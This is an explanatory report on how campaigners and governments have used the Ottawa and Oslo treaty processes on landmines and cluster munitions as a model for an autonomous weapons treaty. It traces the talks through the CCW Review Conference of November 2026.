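# The cluster munitions precedent in the campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty

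## How were landmines and cluster munitions banned outside the UN weapons convention?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN weapons convention, but have not started negotiating a treaty. Some governments and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argue that willing states should write one elsewhere, without waiting for China, Russia or the United States. They cite two earlier treaties made this way, on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) makes the case at length.

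An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets based on sensor data, without a person choosing each target. Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer and Human Rights Watch researcher, uses nearly the same definition in a 2023 Just Security essay that recommends the cluster munitions talks as a model. The same drone can fall inside or outside the definition, depending on whether an operator picks the target.

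### The convention and its consensus rule

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty. Its main text sets out how the treaty operates, and the rules on weapons are in separate protocols, five so far, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard. The convention had 128 parties in November 2026, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

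To add a protocol, the parties first agree on a negotiating mandate, which is a formal decision to negotiate a text rather than just discuss the subject. They then negotiate and adopt the protocol, and each government decides whether to be bound by it. The parties usually make the important decisions at the Review Conference, which normally meets every five years.

The parties take these steps by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion quoted by Human Rights Watch defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single state can therefore block a proposal that all the others support, at any stage, including the adoption of the agenda. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. Delegates spent two of the meeting's five days on procedure and the other three in informal sessions.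 Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November 2026 Review Conference, and that the word was removed.

### Landmines: the Ottawa process

Governments first acted outside the CCW on antipersonnel landmines. By the mid-1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of groups, was calling for a total ban, as were the UN refugee agency, UNICEF, the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross. The CCW's First Review Conference instead produced a revised protocol in 1996 that restricted mines but did not ban them.

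That October, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa. At the close of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Delegates worked on the text at conferences in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels during the first half of 1997. The final negotiations took place from 1 to 18 September in Oslo, where the United States pushed for a geographic exception and looser definitions, and campaigners successfully lobbied against both. In December, by Human Rights Watch's count, 121 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, but China, Russia and the United States did not.

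### Cluster munitions: the Oslo process

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, known as submunitions, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode lie in the ground like landmines. Sweden led an unsuccessful attempt to ban cluster munitions in 1974, and little happened for the next three decades.

The war between Israel and Hezbollah in summer 2006 changed that. Israeli forces fired large quantities of submunitions into southern Lebanon in the last three days of fighting, and hundreds of thousands failed to explode. *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012), a doctoral thesis based on nearly 90 interviews, shows why this mattered so much in Norway. Norway's army owned shells filled with essentially the same submunition that Israel had used, the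 M-85, which has a device meant to destroy it if it does not explode on impact. The government had defended such shells by saying that less than 1 per cent of the submunitions would fail. In September 2006 the army tested 192 shells in perfect conditions, and 104 of their 9,408 submunitions failed, or about 1.1 per cent. A Norwegian defence scientist then examined strike sites in Lebanon and estimated the failure rate there at 5 to 10 per cent.

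By 24 October Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had told parliament that Norway would take the lead on an international ban on cluster munitions. The CCW's Third Review Conference opened in Geneva two weeks later. A group of states asked it for a mandate to negotiate on them, and at least 25 of the 100 parties backed a joint statement calling for action. Britain, which seemed to be acting for the other permanent members of the Security Council as well as for India and Pakistan, held out for weaker wording. The conference agreed to hold another meeting to "consider further the application and implementation of existing international humanitarian law" to such weapons. Mexico dissociated itself from the result but did not block it.

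Human Rights Watch places Norway's announcement of a separate process on the last day of that conference. Borrie puts it a day earlier: the press release bore the date of 17 November, but delegates had it the afternoon before. A day hardly matters in itself. The order of events does, a little, because campaigners tend to tell the story as one in which the CCW failed and Norway responded. Norwegian officials had been looking for partners since early 2006, half expecting to leave the CCW, and the government announced its conference before the one in Geneva had finished. (Borrie attended the talks as a UN researcher and Human Rights Watch campaigned at them, so neither is a detached witness.)

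Norway hoped at least 30 governments would attend its conference in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 49 did. All but Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed the Oslo Declaration, which committed the 46 endorsing governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording was deliberately ambiguous, so governments that wanted to ban all cluster munitions could endorse it alongside those that considered their own stocks acceptable.

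States spent most of the next fifteen months settling what the phrase meant. In Lima, in May 2007, 67 states discussed a first outline structured like the Mine Ban Treaty. In Vienna that December, 138 states discussed a text that now defined cluster munitions broadly, banned everything within the definition, and left three blank lines for exceptions. Any government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for an exception. At the same meeting, a Norwegian aid group, a bomb disposal expert and Norway's defence research institute presented their study of the M-85 in Lebanon. It found a failure rate of about 10 per cent, and after that few delegations took claims of 99 per cent reliability seriously.

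About 15 governments, mostly American allies such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan, thought they were losing control of the process. At the Wellington meeting in February 2008 they demanded that their own proposals go into the draft treaty, and threatened to walk out. Their proposals went into an annex instead. They also endorsed the Wellington Declaration, which forwarded the draft to a final conference in Dublin.

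By the Dublin negotiations of 19 to 30 May 2008, the hardest question had shifted from which weapons to ban to whether a member state's soldiers could still fight alongside Americans who used them. The United States did not attend, but it had pressed its allies on this point for months. Campaigners disliked the resulting Article 21, which allows joint operations with states outside the treaty. The allies made concessions too. Britain announced on 28 May that it would give up all its cluster bombs, including those in service. The treaty exempts some advanced munitions whose few submunitions use sensors to find individual vehicles. These come rather close to being autonomous weapons under the definition given earlier.

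The states agreed on the text that evening and formally adopted it on 30 May. The *Final Document* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, as the Dublin meeting was officially known, lists 107 participating states and 20 observers. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil, which all possessed cluster munitions, had taken no part in the process.

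Meanwhile, work on cluster munitions continued in the CCW. The United States had opposed negotiating on them there until November 2006, but came out in favour in June 2007. Several European governments also liked the idea, since a CCW agreement might at least include the biggest users. The talks lasted until late 2011, when more than 50 states, most of them members of the new convention, used the consensus rule to block a draft that they thought would weaken the convention, just as their opponents had used the rule earlier.

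### Declarations, drafts and votes

Three procedural features set the Oslo process apart from the CCW, and the Ottawa process had used versions of all of them. One was that only states that had endorsed the Wellington Declaration could take part fully in the Dublin conference, while others could attend as observers. The equivalent for landmines was the Brussels Declaration of June 1997. This requirement kept governments that opposed any treaty from joining the negotiations and obstructing them. Docherty, in Just Security, credits this step with ensuring that participants agreed on the underlying purpose from the start. They did agree that there should be a treaty, but they agreed less on its content, since Borrie shows them still arguing over which weapons to ban well into the Dublin conference.

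The second device was control of the draft. A core group of seven ran the process: Norway, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. The Acronym Institute (2008), a disarmament research group, described the whole initiative as the work of small and medium-sized states together with the UN, the Red Cross and campaigners, and the list bears this out. (Canada's partners on landmines had been a larger group: Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland.)

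UN negotiators usually work from a text that keeps every disputed option, including the weakest, in square brackets. The core group instead wrote a draft without brackets and revised it after taking comments at the end of each meeting. Its members disagreed on substance. Norway wanted to exempt the sensor-guided submunitions, while Austria leaned towards a ban with almost no exceptions. But they agreed on who would write the draft. The Dublin rules made the core group's draft the basic proposal, so a government that wanted different wording had to win support for a change.

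The conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) required delegates to seek general agreement first. If that failed, two-thirds of the states present and voting could decide a matter of substance. If all 107 participants had voted, blocking a decision would have taken 36 votes, and there were about 15 dissatisfied allies. The landmine negotiations in Oslo also had a two-thirds rule. No one called a vote on either treaty's text.

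It is hard to say how much the voting rule contributed, since nobody used it. Docherty thinks the option of voting was enough to remove the threat of a veto, and the arithmetic supports this, because fifteen states could not have stopped the treaty. But in Borrie's account of the last days in Dublin, the conference president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, sought a text that no delegation would reject. He and his team held more than 30 private meetings on 27 May, and he refused the campaigners' changes to Article 21 because Britain and Canada would not accept them. The fifteen states could still have declined to join the treaty, and a ban without the European members of NATO would have been worth much less.

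### Nuclear weapons: the General Assembly variant

States can also negotiate a treaty outside a consensus body without leaving the UN. A majority of the General Assembly can vote to open negotiations at a UN conference, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

In that case, the stalled forum was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members also review it by consensus. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, using the humanitarian approach that had worked for cluster munitions. When the treaty's 2015 review ended without an agreed declaration, supporters of a ban went to the General Assembly. 138 states voted there to set up a working group, which recommended a treaty, and in 2016 the Assembly voted to convene a conference to negotiate one.

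The negotiators met in New York for a week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. States did not have to endorse a declaration to take part, because the General Assembly's resolution had already set the goal. The nuclear-armed states chose not to attend. Human Rights Watch notes that campaigners had less access than in Oslo or Dublin, and neither they nor the Red Cross could attend the closed sessions on the final text. Like the other two conferences, this one had a two-thirds rule, but this time the states voted, adopting the treaty with one vote against and one abstention.

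## What do campaigners say these treaties show about autonomous weapons?

Campaigners infer from the landmine and cluster munitions treaties that governments wanting rules on autonomous weapons should stop waiting for those that do not. They rarely set the argument out step by step, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The CCW works by consensus, and a few states use that rule to block a treaty on autonomous weapons.
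2. Most states want such a treaty.
3. Willing majorities have made strong weapons treaties in other forums.
4. Those treaties influence even the states that stay out.
5. The majority should therefore negotiate on autonomous weapons in another forum.

The first premise has held up well, most recently at the Review Conference of November 2026. The second is also true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Stop Killer Robots' August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol), but a government can want one and still prefer to negotiate it inside the CCW. The fourth premise matters most, because without it the treaty would bind only the governments that least needed to be bound.

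### How the argument took shape

In late 2021 campaigners were still asking for a CCW protocol. Shortly before the CCW's Review Conference that December, Human Rights Watch (2021) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*. They urged the parties to agree on a negotiating mandate, and to start negotiations elsewhere only if that failed.

Campaigners also note that some governments argued the existing laws of war already dealt with cluster munitions, and others wrote specific rules anyway. India, Russia and the United States now make the same argument about autonomous weapons. *Crunch Time* pairs this example with blinding lasers, which CCW parties banned in 1995 before armies had adopted them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) still cites the laser ban as proof that early action works. The parties agreed on that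 ban by consensus, which is evidence against the view that the CCW cannot produce one.

The December 2021 conference ended with a mandate to "consider proposals" at ten more days of talks. In a press release that day, Stop Killer Robots compared the situation to the conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. It said a process outside the forum was likely and appeared to be the only way forward. UNA-UK, the British United Nations association and a member of the campaign, republished the release as *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. The release also lists Amnesty International, which had run a social media action with the campaign that November, among the organisations calling for new law. Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK expected a majority of states to start work on a treaty in 2022.

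In *Article 36 Podcast episode 8* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2022), a month after the conference, Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36 called it "really, really awful". He said he was not disheartened, because the CCW had clearly shown that it could not make progress, and supporters of a treaty could build on that. He thought governments would have to choose between the General Assembly and a freestanding treaty, and he preferred the latter.

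Moyes also modified the fourth premise. He argued that Russia, the United States, China and India are competing in a way that makes each unwilling to accept limits first, although all of them would be safer with limits. Other governments should therefore write the rules, he said, and hold the four to them whether or not the four join. Elizabeth Minor added that nobody could wait until those four were ready. This approach relies on a prediction about how governments respond to disapproval, so the evidence for it has to come from the earlier treaties. Moyes was also sure that states would act within twelve months, but almost five years later they had not started negotiating.

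He and several of the others were recommending a method they had used themselves. Moyes had co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the 2008 treaty, and led its work on definitions, according to his openDemocracy author profile, *Richard Moyes*. Thomas Nash coordinated the coalition for seven years until January 2011 (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2011), and he and Moyes then founded Article 36. The group now claims that Article 36 "and its staff" played a leading role in the treaty, but only the staff could have done so, since the organisation was founded three years later. Steve Goose, who chaired the coalition when Nash left, was running the arms division of Human Rights Watch by 2022. These campaigners know better than almost anyone how the Oslo process worked, but they also have every reason to think well of it.

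### The fullest version: *An Agenda for Action*

By November 2022 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had stopped asking for a CCW mandate. Bonnie Docherty and a group of Harvard students wrote *An Agenda for Action*, which Goose edited with his colleague Mary Wareham. It identifies four features that the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear negotiations shared, and argues that the CCW lacks all four.

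The first is a common purpose, which governments had agreed on in all three cases before negotiations began. In the CCW, by contrast, most governments want some mixture of bans and regulations, while the United States and others prefer voluntary commitments and Russia opposes new rules of any kind. No compromise wording could have reconciled Russia and Cuba at the July 2022 meeting. Russia defended autonomous weapons on the grounds that a machine cannot panic, and Cuba replied that panic might be a good quality in a soldier.

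The second feature is voting. Human Rights Watch argues that consensus formally gives every state a veto, but that not every state can use it in practice. A major power can block a proposal with few consequences, while a small state that did so might offend an ally it depended on. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the nuclear weapons treaty, and under consensus it could have blocked the treaty alone. Some states shared campaigners' frustration with consensus, and at the end of the 2021 Review Conference, Switzerland and 15 others warned against abusing it.

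The third lesson campaigners draw is about deadlines. According to Human Rights Watch, the three treaties took seven to fifteen months from launch to adoption. By July 2022, the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than eight years, and its parties could not agree whether to meet for ten days or twenty the following year. The comparison is a little unfair because the treaty figures leave out preparation. Human Rights Watch had itself pointed out in *Crunch Time* that supporters of the nuclear treaty needed several years to reach negotiations.

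The last feature is inclusivity, meaning the participation of a wide range of states, campaigners, survivors and international organisations. In the Oslo process campaigners had almost the same status as governments, although they could not formally propose wording. In July 2022 Russia and India tried to stop campaign groups from commenting on a draft CCW report. They interrupted one group mid-speech, and the chair let it continue only after Canada, the United States and others objected. Docherty wrote in Just Security that in May 2023 Russia also insisted on removing observers from informal sessions, over the objections of 21 countries.

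Inclusivity is in tension with the common purpose, because a process that admits only governments sharing its goal is inclusive in a limited sense. Human Rights Watch accepts this fairly openly, saying that the absence of some major powers from earlier negotiations let negotiators concentrate on the majority's concerns.

The choice of cases is a larger weakness. All three negotiations succeeded, so they cannot show how often a process with these four features fails, or which of the features mattered. The laser ban shows that a consensus forum can sometimes produce a treaty too. The cases do establish that governments have a workable alternative when the CCW deadlocks, which is all the third premise requires.

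Human Rights Watch bases the fourth premise on stigma, the disapproval that a treaty attaches to a weapon. It expects a strong treaty to stigmatise the worst autonomous weapons and set standards of human control for the rest, including for states that do not join. Docherty's 2023 essay offers some evidence from cluster munitions. The United States had used them only once since 2003, in Yemen, and NATO members had refused to give them to Ukraine. But the United States agreed to send them to Ukraine that July, less than two months after she wrote.

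### Bad faith and legitimacy

Some governments that wanted a treaty still hesitated to leave the talks. A few told Human Rights Watch privately that they would seem to be acting in bad faith if they undermined talks they had spent years demanding. Three proposals submitted in March 2022 had made leaving harder. A group led by the United States suggested principles and good practices, Britain suggested a manual on existing law, and others proposed a draft approach to a protocol.

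Human Rights Watch answered that the goal matters more than the forum, and that nothing prevents states from working in both. It also made the rather lawyerly point that the guiding principles CCW parties adopted in 2019 call the convention "an appropriate framework", which does not make it the only one. The cluster munitions talks support the argument that states can work in both forums, since the CCW kept negotiating after the Oslo process ended. But members of the new treaty then blocked the CCW's draft, so leaving a forum does not close it but does change what the governments that left will accept there.

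The worry persisted in March 2026, when the Dutch diplomat In den Bosch, who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, told reporters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree. Al-Monitor (2026) reported this as a risk, but Human Rights Watch would have called it a solution.

The other doubt concerned legitimacy. Would a treaty that states negotiated outside the UN carry less authority than a CCW protocol? Human Rights Watch replied that UN agencies took part in both independent processes, and that the UN Secretary-General is the official keeper of both treaties and convenes their members' meetings. It also compared membership in 2022:

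| Treaty | States that had joined |
|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 164 |
| CCW | 126 |
| CCW protocols | 96 to 119 each |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 110 |

On these figures, the landmine treaty was clearly more widely accepted than the CCW, while the cluster munitions treaty was about as widely accepted as a typical CCW protocol. That is enough to answer the charge that independent treaties are second-class law. But the table counts Luxembourg and Russia equally, so it does not show whether governments with large arsenals take these treaties seriously.

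### Three routes to negotiations

Campaigners have proposed more than one way around a veto. One is an independent process, in which the host governments choose the goal, timetable and rules. *Crunch Time* judged that this might be the quickest and most inclusive option. Its main disadvantage is that it starts without the UN's authority, and the hosts have to persuade other governments to come.

A General Assembly process has authority from the start because almost every state belongs to the Assembly, and this makes the result harder for opponents to dismiss. The 2016 vote to launch talks on banning nuclear weapons passed by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. However, Human Rights Watch considered this route slower and less open to campaigners.

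In 2026, Stop Killer Robots promoted a third possibility, which uses the CCW's own rules. Article 8 of the treaty, the UN's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), lets any party propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties whether they want a conference to consider it. If a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly convene one and invite every state, including those outside the CCW. Russia could vote against the conference but could not prevent it. Any protocol the conference adopted would enter into force once twenty states had consented to be bound.

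It is much less clear whether Russia could prevent the conference from adopting a protocol. Article 8 does not mention consensus. The conference "may agree" on new protocols, which "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", a phrase that refers to the UN conference of 1980 without giving a voting rule. Article 8 uses the same phrase for protocols adopted at Review Conferences, where, as *Crunch Time* explains, the parties require consensus. An opponent would surely cite that practice. Supporters could reply that an Article 8 conference is a separate meeting, in which states outside the CCW participate fully, and that it can write its own rules of procedure. On the wording alone, a majority is entitled to start negotiations but is not assured of being able to adopt a protocol over an objection.

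Opponents might also find an argument in the wording of Article 8, which covers protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons". Autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to a missile, a drone or a gun turret, so a government that wanted to delay could question whether autonomous weapons are a category at all.

### Back to the CCW

In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots again proposed trying the CCW first. It asked the November Review Conference to give states one year to negotiate a protocol, and said states could turn to Article 8 if the conference could not agree. The campaign told governments that the route or forum was "less important than starting the process itself". The briefing does not mention landmines or cluster munitions, though its one-year limit and refusal to let a minority stop the work both resemble the Oslo process.

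The main change since 2022 was that states now had a text. Under a 2023 mandate, the experts' group had been working through successive drafts of what an instrument might contain, known as the rolling text. Article 36, which had wanted to leave the CCW three years earlier, called this work crucial to negotiating a treaty with a broad range of countries in its early 2025 paper *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025). That September, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text "within the CCW". A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the campaign's own monitoring team, Automated Decision Research. Campaigners who wanted those governments on their side had good reason to return to the CCW.

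Campaigners did not expect to get a mandate easily. A week after Brazil's statement, Article 36 rated a veto by Russia, the United States or others as "possible (bordering on likely)" in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Asking for a mandate could still be worthwhile, since a refusal would strengthen the case for pursuing a treaty elsewhere, much as Moyes had argued in 2022.

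Of the states backing the text, 66 were CCW parties, one more than the majority required to call a conference under Article 8. But they had endorsed the text as a basis for negotiations, and a government might do that without agreeing to a conference that Russia and the United States opposed. If two of the 66 declined and no other party took their place, the proposal would fail.

The Review Conference did not grant the mandate. Løvold reports that after a night of concessions the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. He concludes that governments serious about limiting these weapons would now have to do so elsewhere.

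## How far have governments moved towards such a process since 2023?

Since 2023 governments have held at least six conferences on autonomous weapons outside the CCW and voted on the subject four times at the UN General Assembly. They have not begun to write a treaty at the conferences or in the General Assembly. Most governments that want a treaty have used the conferences and votes to press for negotiations inside the CCW.

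The Oslo process moved much faster. Norway announced it in November 2006, and by the end of February 2007, 46 governments had promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. The equivalent today would be a government offering to host negotiations and others committing to finish by a set date.

### From Costa Rica to Vienna

Costa Rica moved first, holding a regional conference outside San José on 23 and 24 February 2023 with FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic reported that nearly every Latin American and Caribbean state attended, along with 13 observer states. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 29 states from the region took part and 33 issued the final statement, the Belén Communiqué, so a few must have joined it without attending.

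The 33 undertook to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", which is much weaker than promising to complete negotiations. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* conceded that the communiqué contained no roadmap. Article 36 still valued it because it made political work outside the CCW seem normal and brought in Caribbean states that had never joined the convention. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, went further and wrote that the conference was "gradually sidelining" the Geneva forum. That proved wrong, as Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the governments that took a proposal to Geneva in 2026.

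Asked about the communiqué, the US State Department (2023) replied that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument.

Other governments soon repeated the call. At an Ibero-American summit in the Dominican Republic, 22 heads of state and government endorsed it. They included the leaders of Spain and Portugal, both NATO members and the first endorsers from outside Latin America and the Caribbean. Luxembourg and the Philippines also hosted conferences. Caribbean governments, meeting in Port of Spain in September 2023, were the most specific about what a treaty should contain. They wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. But they promised only to collaborate on "endeavours aimed at negotiating" such a treaty, and set no deadline. West African governments met in Freetown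 in April 2024 and also called for new binding rules.

Austria held a much bigger conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), more than 1,000 people attended, 144 countries were represented, and the foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke alongside Austria's. Only 49 governments had attended Norway's conference on cluster munitions in Oslo in February 2007, but Norway asked them to endorse a declaration, whereas Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, issued a chair's summary.

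The summary was the chair's own outline of the main points of the discussion, according to the conference programme published by the Austrian Foreign Ministry (2024), so a government could attend without endorsing it. It could be mistaken for a joint commitment because the newspaper Dawn quoted a "final statement" in which the group affirmed "our strong commitment" to work for a legal instrument. Schallenberg did find "strong convergence" on the basic approach of banning systems that armies cannot use lawfully or that are ethically unacceptable and regulating the others, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*.

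Article 36's *Vienna Conference* records that Schallenberg hoped Vienna would start a process. Its results went mostly into existing processes. Austria planned to send the summary to the UN Secretary-General for a report he was preparing. The CCW's experts' group cited both Vienna and Freetown in a 2024 record of its talks, in which a number of delegations asked for a sixth CCW protocol (UN, 2024). Governments and national Red Cross societies could also sign a pledge, "Working with Urgency Towards International Regulation", to keep working on the subject.

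The Vienna conference on autonomous weapons looks more like the three conferences on the effects of nuclear weapons than the Oslo conference of 2007. After those three conferences, supporters of a nuclear ban turned to the General Assembly. Austria had already taken the issue of autonomous weapons to the Assembly six months before the Vienna conference.

### Four votes in New York

The only deadline in these years came from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who recommended in 2023 that states conclude a treaty by 2026. Later that year, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the date in a joint appeal. By November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was describing it as a deadline for launching negotiations, a considerably easier target that states also missed. Governments in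 the Oslo process had some reason to keep to their deadline because they had set it themselves, whereas Guterres could only ask states to meet his.

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* gives the vote counts for the first three years, and Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) gives the count for the fourth.

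| Year | Votes in favour | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the CCW's draft elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

(Løvold's newsletter, *Spoiler Alert*, comes from Lex International, which ABC News calls an advocacy group. It argues openly for a treaty. That hardly affects a vote count, but it is worth remembering when he describes the motives of Russia and the United States.)

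The full Assembly has to vote again on any text the committee approves. It adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, on 2 December 2024. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution. In the committee vote of 29 October 2026, the United States and Israel joined them, bringing the no votes to five, and nine states abstained. The full Assembly does not appear to have voted on that text by early December 2026.

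The first resolution led to a 2024 report in which Guterres warned that "time is running out" for preventive action. The second led to the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, the Assembly's first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen countries that had not joined the CCW. Delegates could also discuss more than the laws of war. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland argued that these weapons are incompatible with the right to life, and several delegations asked whom a court could hold responsible when a machine attacks unlawfully.

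That is as close as the Assembly has come to opening a second forum. Stop Killer Robots complained that in 2024 a few "highly-militarised states" had insisted on changes that greatly narrowed the resolution, and that the final version confined formal work on an instrument to the CCW "for the time being". The 2025 text reinforced this. Its main request was for the CCW's parties to finish the draft elements that their own experts were writing (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In 2026 the committee finally asked for negotiations, but within the CCW.

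The size of these majorities is therefore a little misleading. The Assembly's 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons convened a negotiating conference with 113 votes, fifty fewer than the 2026 text received in committee. The 2026 text instead left the decision to a body in which Russia and the United States can each block it, and some governments probably voted for it for that reason. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it in October, but three weeks later they were resisting binding rules in Geneva, according to two EU diplomats. It is unknown how many of the 163 would vote for a conference run by the Assembly, because nobody has put that question to a vote.

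### Building a majority inside the CCW

In Geneva, meanwhile, the experts' group was working under its 2023 instruction to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, declaring that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of those elements. The formal version, sponsored by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), had 44 supporters. These states argued that any remaining differences could be settled in the negotiations, which they wanted to hold "within the CCW". Norway had given up on the CCW as the forum for a cluster munitions treaty in 2006, but was now asking other states to negotiate there on autonomous weapons.

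Delegates to the CCW's annual meeting that November did little with the paper. They skipped the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, as timed by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

Support nevertheless grew in March 2026, when 26 more countries said they were ready to negotiate on the text, many of them through a statement by the African Group. By 4 September, Automated Decision Research counted 76 such countries, 70 of them CCW parties. Only 65 parties are needed to call a conference under Article 8.

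The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September and adopted their report by consensus. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Reaching consensus required major concessions. According to Human Rights Watch, as Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes, the text lost references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The scope also narrowed from international law as a whole to the laws of war, which left little room for the human rights concerns that governments had raised in New York. Human Rights Watch still thought the text was good enough to start negotiations on.

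Later that month ministers and UN officials gathered in New York for a forum that six governments cosponsored with the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and others. The speakers called for negotiations to begin at the CCW's Review Conference in November, as the title of the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) suggests. They did not use the forum to announce a conference of willing states outside the CCW.

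In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a plan for talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. The plan calls for twenty-five days of talks over three sessions in Geneva in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven countries took the experts' September report as their starting point and did not propose any particular prohibitions.

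Four of them, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, had belonged to the core group that ran the Oslo process. Peru had also belonged to it, and a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, drafted the mandate that the Review Conference would consider. As chair-designate of the relevant committee, he proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Norway told the First Committee that it wanted "a strong negotiation mandate". So almost all the governments that knew best how to negotiate without the major powers were trying to include them. The Oslo process influenced their timetable of a year or two but not their procedure, which still required consensus for every decision.

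### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked it that day over the European Union's right to speak. According to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

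A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. A Stop Killer Robots headline at the conference's midpoint counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. By Thursday evening, Løvold reports, the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". The Oslo core group had avoided this kind of drafting by writing a clean text and making critics win support for each change, whereas in Geneva the supporters of a protocol had to win over the critics.

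They kept trying through Friday night, mostly by making concessions. A draft on Friday afternoon offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements" and no such presumption. At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

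Russia resisted binding rules most stubbornly. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them. European countries were divided. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

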